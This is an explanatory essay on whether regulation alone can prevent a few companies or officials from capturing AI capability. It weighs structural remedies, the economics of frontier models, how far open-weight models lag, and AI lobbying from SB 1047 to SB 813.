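# Can regulation alone stop small groups from capturing AI capability? The case for and against structural alternatives

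## What would it mean for a small group to capture AI capability?

Systems such as ChatGPT run on AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, computers use large amounts of data to adjust the weights until the model can answer questions or write software. This takes so much processing power ("compute") that only a few companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest current capability. Whoever holds the weights and the computers to run them can decide who else may use the model, at what price and for what purposes.

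People disagree about how to keep that control from ending up with a small group. Some argue that regulating those who hold the capability will not be enough, because they will bend the rules, evade them or persuade legislators to repeal them. They conclude that the capability itself must be spread by separating firms, making models freely available, dividing ownership of training runs among many parties, or adopting some form of shared ownership. Others reply that well-designed regulation has limited concentrated power before, and that spreading a dangerous capability creates its own dangers.

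People who worry about concentration can take either side. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in November 2026 that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity (*AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, The Straits Times). Bill Gates told The Economist that history would be "stunned" by the power of three executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (*‘History will be stunned’*, Hindustan Times). Both men asked for government regulation.

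### Three things that go by the name of capture

The most familiar kind is market capture, in which a few firms come to dominate an industry. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into layers, each built on the one before: chips, cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet), models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud layer. Complaints about such dominance usually concern prices, quality and the treatment of smaller rivals. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern in a speech, warning that a few AI companies could take a disproportionate share of the technology's financial gains (covered by The Tribune in *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*).

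Regulatory capture, by contrast, happens when an industry steers the rules, or the regulator, to its own advantage. In 2024, many opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models, called it a disguised attempt by the big AI companies to write their own rules. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post from the bill's supporters, replied that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all opposed it, while Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came round after legislators took account of its comments. That counts against the charge, though perhaps less than the post suggests, because a company can dislike a rule that would burden its smaller rivals more. An industry also steers the rules when it stops a bill.

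A small group captures AI capability when it gains lasting control over the most capable AI systems, or over who may use them and for what. Its power comes from the gap between what it can do and what everyone else can do. Suppose one organisation has a model that can break into almost any computer network, and nobody else has a model that can fix the weaknesses as fast. The organisation can be powerful without selling anything, simply by keeping the model to itself, which is known as exclusive access. A lead that rivals close within a few months would not count as capture, because the control would not last.

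The three can occur separately. Three firms might share the whole market for AI models while selling the same service to everybody, including their critics, and a defence ministry might train the best model and never offer it for sale. But the three also reinforce one another. Narechania and Sitaraman observe that economic power often turns into political power, with lobbying that ranges from setting the agenda to preventing regulation altogether. Weak rules then leave a leading developer freer to choose who gets its best system.

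A small group could capture AI capability without any AI system misbehaving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists concentrated power among the cases where the technology may do exactly what its operators intend. It also cautions that concentrated power alone does not show that people will be permanently disempowered. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how influence turns into harm, and why courts, elections, competitors or other means of correction fail to stop it.

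### Who the captors might be

Company heads are the obvious candidates, and Gates named three of them, but government officials could equally capture AI capability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes corporations concentrating power through self-reinforcing advantages in data and compute, and states doing so through AI surveillance and automated government. It notes that democratic governments have also greatly increased their spending on AI surveillance. The captor could be a head of state, or a much lower-ranking official who runs the agency that operates or licenses powerful models. At the extreme, a small group might use AI to seize a state.

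The candidates may also work together. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 specialists, imagined the three largest private AI corporations gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance. In that example it is hard to say who has captured what. The range of possible captors affects the choice of remedy, because moving control of AI from a company to a ministry guards against capture by the company's head but puts officials in a better position to capture it.

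### Conduct rules and structural measures

Two possible laws about cloud computing show the central distinction. Suppose a company rents out computers to AI developers and also develops its own model. A legislature could ban cloud providers from favouring their own models, or it could ban them from owning model developers.

The ban on favouritism is a conduct rule, a legal or contractual rule on what the holder of a capability must or must not do, and it leaves the holder in place. The ban on ownership is a structural measure, which changes who owns, holds or makes decisions about AI capability. This type of structural measure is called structural separation, and it bars one company from owning businesses at two linked levels of an industry. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists other forms structural separation could take in AI, such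 as banning chip designers from investing in AI developers.

To enforce the rule against favouritism, a regulator must keep checking whether rival developers get the same prices and treatment as the provider's own team. A rival that notices unfair treatment may be afraid to complain about a supplier it depends on. To enforce the ban on ownership, the regulator mostly needs to know what the company owns. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider the ban easier to administer. They think the rule against favouritism is still needed, because a cloud provider with no model of its own could turn customers away or charge them prohibitive prices.

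The U.S. Department of Justice made a similar comparison for mergers in its *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020), which strongly preferred structural remedies and called them "clean and certain" (quoted by JD Supra, a legal news site). It said that conduct remedies replace the market with central decision-making and are hard to draft and enforce. The department withdrew the manual in April 2022, so the passage is evidence of how lawyers draw the distinction, not of current policy.

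Both sentences about the cloud provider are laws, which is easy to forget when people contrast "regulation" with "structural alternatives". The United States imposed a structural separation by law as early as 1906, when the Hepburn Act barred railroads, with one exception, from carrying the goods of companies in which they held a stake. SB 1047 combined both kinds of law, though most of it was conduct rules. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud, according to *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), by the bill's co-sponsor Economic Security California Action. A public cloud is a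 structural measure because it changes who holds capability, if only a little.

Structural measures need not come from law. A developer can publish its weights, or sign a contract that gives others a share of its profits or a vote on its decisions. Engineers can also find ways to train one model on computers with many different owners.

### What a measure can spread

"Spreading AI capability" can mean spreading possession, access, decision rights or income. This list adapts one in *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which covers use, development, profits and governance. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues drew up their list after noticing that AI companies used the word "democratise" for several aims at once.

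Possession means holding the models and the computers. Stability AI spread possession of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by letting anyone download the model, run it at home and modify it, subject to terms of use. Publishing a model's trained weights this way is called releasing open weights. Possession is difficult to take back. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academics and others it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them within about a week.

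Access means being able to use a model that someone else holds, such as through a website or a paid connection. Millions of people can have access while the developer keeps the only copy of the weights. The developer can then raise the price, withdraw the service or reserve a stronger version for itself.

Decision rights are a say over what developers build, whom they release it to and on what terms. One way to spread these rights is to put such questions to a panel of citizens, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, who spend time with experts before they answer. Meta has run pilots of this kind. How far such a panel spreads decision rights depends on whether the company must follow the panel's recommendations.

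Income is a share of the profits. The best-known scheme for sharing them is the Windfall Clause, a voluntary contract. A firm that signs it must donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when those profits exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, for example 1%.

Some of these can be shared without the others. A company could honour the Windfall Clause in full, sell cheap access in every country, and still decide alone what the most capable model does. That would be capture of AI capability by the definition above. Sharing income or revocable access doesn't change who controls the model, but giving others possession of it, binding decision rights, or access the company has no power to refuse does.

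The four can also conflict. Seger and colleagues point out that if the public had a real say, it might vote to restrict access to a model. Their example is an AI drug-discovery tool that a malicious user could use to find new toxins. If only a few supervised researchers used the tool, everyone could still have the medicines. Seger and colleagues give governance priority because they think wider use, development and profits are valuable only when they serve the interests and wishes of the people affected.

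### Two readings of the claim

The claim that regulation alone cannot stop capture has a broad and a narrow reading. On the broad reading, no law can stop capture because the companies or officials concerned will get round it, so protection has to come from technology or private organisation. On the narrow reading, rules on conduct cannot stop capture by themselves, and the law should also change who holds AI or makes decisions about it. Someone who accepts the narrow reading may want much more law than there is now.

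An opinion piece by Ionov in October 2024 used SB 1047 to argue for the claim. It proposed building AI on blockchains, which are records that many computers keep jointly without a central owner. That puts the piece close to the broad reading. The blockchain company Ontology had drawn the same lesson from the bill that August. Its *Why Elon Musk’s Support for California’s AI Bill Highlights the Need* (2024) argues that the "real solution lies in decentralization", but Ontology has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

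SB 1047 is weak evidence for such a large claim. At most, it suggests that AI laws are hard to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, about ten days before Ionov's piece, which still treated it as pending. The bill never took effect, so it could not have failed in practice. Its main purpose was also to prevent catastrophic harm from large models, regardless of who held them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did say that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also said that California may well need its own rules.

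Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) give a more careful version in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. They start from an old problem in economics. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero, and the people who produce it earn little. AI makes it easier for everyone to extract value from public information, so the gains go to whoever has the most capital to act on it. Taken to its limit, this process ends in what they call a "capital singularity", with financial and informational power in the hands of very few actors or even one.

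Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone could stop a small group from capturing AI capability. They argue that AI labs and other organisations that stand to gain from concentrated capital have political influence, that regulation responds slowly and covers only part of the problem, and that many sovereign states would have to coordinate. They state these reasons briefly and do not test them against cases.

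The reasons also do not all support the same reading. Slow and partial coverage is mainly a problem for conduct rules, which have to anticipate each kind of bad behaviour. The labs' political weight is a problem for any law they dislike, and they would presumably dislike a forced break-up more than a reporting duty. The need for many states to agree is a problem for structural laws as well as conduct rules. So if the political argument is sound, it undermines the narrow reading's remedy as well as the rules it was supposed to improve on.

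Vincent and colleagues lean towards the broad reading, since they count public ownership of AI as a form of regulation and doubt that too. They are no more confident about open models, which may stay behind the best closed ones and may mostly benefit those with capital. They propose instead that the people who produce information bargain collectively with AI companies over its use. Yet this alternative also depends on regulators, because bargaining on that scale could look like an illegal cartel. They therefore ask competition authorities to issue rules that protect it.

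Narechania and Sitaraman are closer to the narrow reading. They call a structural approach "an essential complement" to rules on conduct, and nearly everything they propose would need legislation or public money. They also dispute that AI moves too fast to regulate. Products change quickly, they argue, but the layers of the industry and the concentration within them have stayed fairly stable. Like Vincent and colleagues, they worry about the companies' political power, but they see it as a reason to regulate early, because a young industry has less power to block rules than a mature one. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, similarly warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first, which assumes that regulators are able to.

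Other critics object to spreading capability as a remedy, even if they agree that rules are weak. They argue that many holders of a dangerous system may be harder to watch than a few. *Democratising AI* raises this worry about open release, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says of concentrated access and wide diffusion that "neither pattern is automatically safe".

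## Does AI capability concentrate by itself?

If rivals can always catch up within a few months, at a cost they can afford, no lead lasts long enough to count as capture, and much of the dispute over rules and structural measures no longer matters. But capture could result from ordinary business decisions, without anybody planning it, if the economics of AI favour one or two producers.

### When one producer is cheaper than two

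Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. The condition is then

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

which means that one firm producing everything spends less than two firms that divide the work.

Products that cost a lot to develop and little to supply can meet this condition. Suppose that training an AI model costs $1 billion, each answer costs a tenth of a cent, and customers ask a trillion questions. A single firm spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on answers, or 0.2 cents a question. If two firms each answer half the questions, each spends $1 billion on training and $500 million on answers, for a total of $3 billion, or 0.3 cents a question.

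Competition in such a market tends not to last. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If somebody builds a second factory, the two owners undercut each other until the price of a ball falls to the cost of making one more, and neither recovers the cost of building their factory. Investors who foresee this don't build the second factory.

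But the size of the market matters as much as the training cost. If customers ask 100 trillion questions instead of one trillion, a single firm spends $101 billion and two firms spend $102 billion. The condition still holds, but duplication adds only 1% to the total cost, and a newcomer with a slightly better model could charge enough to cover that.

### Does AI fit the description?

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI capability does concentrate by itself. A developer pays for training before it has any customers, while answering each query costs little, so the average cost of a query falls as more people use the model. Data adds to the upfront cost. Developers have to clean and label even free text, good specialist data is expensive, and websites such as Reddit now charge for text they used to give away. They conclude that only one or a few large general models are likely to emerge in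 some fields, perhaps many.

They also describe a feedback loop. The developer of the first application in a market learns what customers ask for and how they react to the answers. Training on that information improves the answers, which attracts more customers, who supply more information. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join. A small early lead could grow until no competitor can close it.

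Goldstein and Salib reply to the cost argument by comparing the cost of training with the size of the market. OpenAI spent about $100 million on training GPT-4, and guesses for GPT-5 go as high as $1 billion. Running the models for ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. At $1 billion, training would be about a sixth of the total cost, which puts AI between the two markets in the example above.

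However, the comparison leaves out the cost of researchers, experiments and failed training runs, and a frontier developer pays again for the next model a few months later. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But if a company has to keep investing at that rate to stay at the frontier, the investment is a fixed cost, and AI is closer to a natural monopoly than the cost of one training run suggests.

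The claim that newcomers can enter has historical support. In 2017 Google had money, computers and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which its researchers had just invented. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025.

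As for the feedback loop, Goldstein and Salib argue that user data no longer drives progress. Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning. They build virtual environments with hard problems whose answers a computer can check, let the model make many attempts, and adjust its weights to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. The scarce input is well-built environments rather than user data. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data might matter again if models had to learn practical trades, for example by watching an electrician on video and directing the work.

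This is a good answer to the feedback loop, at least for subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It is weaker evidence that rivals can keep up, because the environments and the compute for all those attempts also cost money.

Goldstein and Salib also defend some market power. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that innovation peaks when firms face enough competition to push them to innovate but can still profit from what they invent. AI may be near that point, because about four frontier firms earn a premium on each new model until competitors catch up. Goldstein and Salib would therefore do nothing about market power for now, and they reject the utility-style regulation that Narechania and Sitaraman propose.

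But that argument is about prices, quality and innovation, the usual concerns of market capture. In Goldstein and Salib's own sketch of a competitive future, four companies have automated about 6% of the world economy by 2045. Each takes in $10 trillion a year and keeps only 1% of it as profit, yet Goldstein and Salib describe the companies as immensely powerful. Thin margins would be good for customers, but they would not give anyone outside those companies a say over the AI systems.

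### How cheaply can a rival follow?

The reply to Narechania and Sitaraman depends most on what Goldstein and Salib call fast following. They argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap, partly because algorithms improve. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, which means that algorithms become about 2.8 times more efficient each year.

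How much a follower saves by waiting depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they become g times more efficient each year, matching a model that cost $1 billion will cost $1 billion ÷ g^t after t years. After six months, t is 0.5, so the follower's cost is $1 billion divided by the square root of g. The table shows the result for a gain close to Ho and colleagues' estimate and for two faster ones.

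| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost of matching after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $577 million | $333 million | $111 million |
| 6 times | $408 million | $167 million | $28 million |
| 16 times | $250 million | $63 million | $4 million |

"Cheap" is too strong a word for following within six months, whichever figure is used. A large company or a government could pay $250 million, but most universities and start-ups could not. The word may be right about following in general, because a follower who can wait two years pays far less.

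Goldstein and Salib's other reason is that performance rises very slowly with compute. Doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, so a developer who accepts a slightly worse model can save most of the money. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time but much better than GPT-4, which had cost about twenty times as much some 21 months earlier. That is equivalent to the cost falling by a factor of between five and six each year.

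Critics of the $5 million figure point out that it excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's result for about $5 million. This is possible because DeepSeek published its methods. Following the leading developers is cheap when they publish their ideas or the ideas leak.

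### How far behind are the followers?

In practice, followers have stayed close. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

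The same data suggest that matching a leading model later can take even less compute than the table implies. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148, while GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used eleven times as much compute for GPT-5, though it marks that estimate as speculative. Even if algorithms became sixteen times more efficient each year, that would explain only a fourfold reduction in compute over six months. Moonshot also needed somewhat less compute because it settled for a slightly lower score, and followers can reduce compute further by training on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

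Open models can lag further behind in the abilities that matter most for power than an overall index suggests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on cyber tests in October 2026.

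The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and placed GLM-5.2's overall level near that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months.

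Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused similar confusion in July 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Amodei had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, but a joint test by the British and American institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. So Amodei may have been right about cyber capabilities, even though the general benchmarks made the gap look small.

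A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the public index that yaroslavvb used, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If frontier developers progress faster, a four-month lag means a larger gap in capability than before.

Still, the followers' models are useful as well as high-scoring. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an industry newsletter analysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but they judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

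A lead of four to seven months is too short to count as capture, but the same few companies renew it with every release, so they always have the best model even though rivals soon match each one. How much power this gives them depends on what they can do with a new ability in the half year before anyone else has it.

### Would a small budget catch up in the end?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes a bolder claim than Goldstein and Salib. It concludes that a leader whose spending grows every year will eventually have very little advantage over a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training.

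Their yardstick is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better. Earlier experiments with language models produced a formula for the loss a developer can reach with C units of compute:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute doesn't reduce the 1.7 term. The other term shrinks slowly as compute grows. The formula gives a loss of about 1.84 with 10^25 arithmetic operations and 1.80 with ten times as many.

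Each year, Gundlach and colleagues assume, hardware does 1.4 times more computing per dollar and better algorithms get 2.8 times more out of the same computing. Both developers benefit from this, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9 times a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, and its effective compute grows 14 times. If both start with C0, the compute that $1,000 buys (about 10^20 operations), the gap in loss after t years is

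1070 × (3.9^t × C0)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C0)^(−0.155)

At first the leader pulls away. Then both approach the same floor, and the gap narrows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment when the gap is widest:

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.9) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.6)

or about 3.3 years. The gap is then about 0.20. After ten years it is 0.09, although the leader by then spends more than $300 million on a model and the meek developer still spends $1,000.

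Under these equations, the meek developer takes 1.9 times as long as the leader to reach any given loss, so it reaches the leader's year-ten loss only in year nineteen. Its lag in years keeps growing even as the gap in loss shrinks. Convergence therefore matters only if small differences in loss have little effect on what a model can do.

Small differences in accuracy can matter a lot on long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues find that the more steps a model has to get right in a row, the longer the leader keeps its advantage. Suppose one model gets 95% of steps right and another gets 90%. The first is only slightly better on a single step, but it completes twenty steps in a row 36% of the time, compared with 12% for the second.

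People who only want to run a good model catch up sooner than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they found. On a public leaderboard, the best cheap models converged quickly on the best models overall. Their evidence on training was inconclusive, but the gap seemed constant or even growing. Anyone who wants to run a model cheaply needs its developer to sell access or publish the weights, so falling prices alone do not give more people possession of a model.

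The formula describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things no human wrote down. This is also a problem for Goldstein and Salib, who rely on reinforcement learning to dismiss network effects. The slow growth of performance with compute, which is supposed to make it cheap to follow the leading developers, is a finding about the older, imitation-based training.

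Contests are another exception to convergence. In competitive games, a player with a small edge may win nearly every time, and a player with more compute may keep extending its lead. Cyberattack and defence could work the same way, which would make convergence least reliable for one of the abilities most useful for seizing power.

Gundlach and colleagues expect a "governance window" before the gap closes, when a few large developers are far ahead. Regulators would have few companies to watch and could use the time to prepare. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that small groups could accumulate power and influence in the same period.

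### What could make a lead last

*Meek Models* assumes in its equations that the leader and follower get the same algorithmic improvements at the same time. This assumption would fail if a developer used its own AI to do much of its research and kept the results secret.

Suppose a company leads a rival by four months and its AI then doubles the speed of its research. After a year, the company has made two years of progress at the old pace, while the rival has made one. The lead has grown from four months of progress to sixteen. But if the rival gets equally good AI four months after the leader and also doubles its research speed, it will still be four months behind, a gap equal to eight months of progress at the old pace.

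Automated research therefore makes a lead last only if the leader gets more out of it than its rival can. More compute could give the leader that advantage. Automated researchers need compute both to run and to do experiments, so a company with ten times the compute can run many more of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Zhipu's GLM models have still stayed within months of the frontier. A shortage of compute has not stopped followers from keeping up while people do most of the research and their ideas spread. The same shortage could hurt followers much more if AI did the research.

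Developers can also be further ahead than outsiders can see, because public comparisons count from a model's release. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI published results for o3 in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025, nearly four months later. That gap is as long as the average lag of open models. If a developer uses every new model privately for four months, a follower who seems to be four months behind is actually eight months behind. Some systems are not released at all. Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased in May 2026.

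Control of hardware could concentrate capability even if models spread. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models. They acknowledge that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, and say that a supplier with market power in those markets might take the gains that AI companies lose to competition. Narechania and Sitaraman add that developers who use open models may still have to rent computers from the dominant cloud companies to reach many customers.

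A large buyer can also leave others without supplies. Apple reportedly reserved all the capacity that TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had for making what was then its most advanced type of chip. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, faces new competitors, including AMD, Intel and Google. Google already owns one of the three largest clouds and trains frontier models, so its entry makes the chip market more competitive but also brings more of the industry under one owner.

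Customers may also find it hard to leave an AI provider. In November 2026, von Thun argued in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks and that developers are looking to personal agents to keep their users. An agent is an AI system that acts for someone, for instance by buying things, sending emails or making reservations. Once an agent knows a person's preferences and has access to their bank, calendar and email, switching to another agent is much harder than switching between chatbots.

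Companies that already control widely used services have a head start. Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office, and von Thun says they also restrict rivals' access to those services. This revives a version of the feedback loop that Goldstein and Salib dismissed, because a person's data can make an agent more useful to that person even if it does little to improve the model's mathematics.

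Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. His claim is a prediction, and he gives no figures on how often people switch. He concedes that the market for agents is still competitive. If he is right, the most direct result would be that the few companies controlling the agents capture the market. They would capture AI capability too if they could also decide which models people use and for what.

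### How few firms hold models and compute

Goldstein and Salib count three companies at the very frontier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or "maybe three and a half" with xAI. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 show a slightly different group, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all having models that scored above 155. The newest models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored between 149.9 and 151.6, with margins of error that overlapped those of the American models. Seven companies in two countries were therefore within about ten points of one another.

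Compute is concentrated in fewer companies. The most recent figure is Türk's, which puts the share of five companies at more than 70%. Narechania and Sitaraman, using figures mostly from 2022 and 2023, reported that Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI graphics chips, that TSMC made those chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print the smallest chips. The closest followers have kept up by copying methods and using compute sparingly. They would find it much harder to keep up if progress came to depend mainly on how many computers a company owns.

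## Can AI companies shape the rules meant to limit them?

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and such small, wealthy groups tend to do well in politics. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

One of Stigler's examples was the American limit on oil imports, which raised the amount Americans paid for petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Hardly anyone would spend time and money on politics to save $25, or even find out that they were paying it. The oil companies each stood to gain a great deal, so they had good reason to lobby and finance campaigns. A legislator who opposed the limit would have made determined enemies of the companies while gaining few votes. According to ProMarket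 (2021), Stigler drew on the work of Mancur Olson, who held that a compact group can organise more easily than a large, scattered one.

Stigler also explained why the oil companies didn't simply take cash. He thought $2.5 billion would have suited them just as well, but every new refinery could have claimed a share. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter. The board that licensed American airlines, for example, had not let in a single new major carrier since 1938.

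Stigler's theory describes a tendency, but his famous sentence makes it sound like a law. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Stigler accepted that some rules do burden an industry, though he thought them exceptional, and his own statistical test on occupational licensing gave weak results. His argument also depends on an inattentive public, and voters who care strongly about an issue are harder to ignore.

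### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for regulatory capture in American AI policy. They define capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, a few of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

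Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for example by telling them that regulation would hand victory to China. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. Influence through the media came up in seven, as did the status of company executives and engineers.

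Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about the entry barriers Stigler had in mind. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

The counts reflect what a small, non-random group of experts had noticed. Wei and colleagues gave them a list of mechanisms and asked which were at work, so the method was suited to finding influence but could not measure its effect. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. They also say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

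Lobbying is the easiest form of industry influence to document. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. This figure measures lobbying effort, which may not succeed.

Companies' expertise may matter more, because a government can't easily do without it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight over technical details, where they know more than anybody else. Companies can also withhold information, and one expert mentioned how little OpenAI published about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. None of this requires bribery or even bad faith, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*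 (2025) likewise notes that capture need not be corrupt.

People also move between government and industry, and take their contacts with them. Two experts independently told Wei and colleagues about Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Other experts said such moves were not yet a major problem in American AI policy but could become one once regulators had rules to enforce, because companies would pay well for people who had helped write them.

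### From SB 1047 to SB 813

After Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts to recommend rules. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the bill, drew on their report for a successor, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom signed it in 2025. It left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to switch off their models. It relies mainly on disclosure, requiring developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026).

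New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it took effect. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments she had sought. The amendments brought the text close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a system of state-approved organisations that can audit AI systems, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register. OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 813, and they had some reason to like it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that developers don't need an audit to do business, but getting one may reduce their legal liability.

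The mild law did not satisfy Governor Newsom, as the companies may have hoped it would. Nine days after signing it, he issued an order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of stationing auditors inside frontier developers and creating a government-verified "kill switch".

Capture theory explains 2024 to 2025, when the bills moved towards what the companies could accept, better than it explains 2026, when California began to add to them. Even the earlier period is not clear proof of capture. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, SB 53 is a product of capture only if the public would have been better off with something like SB 1047, and Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 was badly aimed.

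### The attempt to override the states

Technology companies have also tried to shift rule-making from the states to the federal government through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies say they want to avoid 50 different sets of rules. Policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) said that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for pre-emption. Whether it weakens regulation depends on what the federal law puts in place of the state laws.

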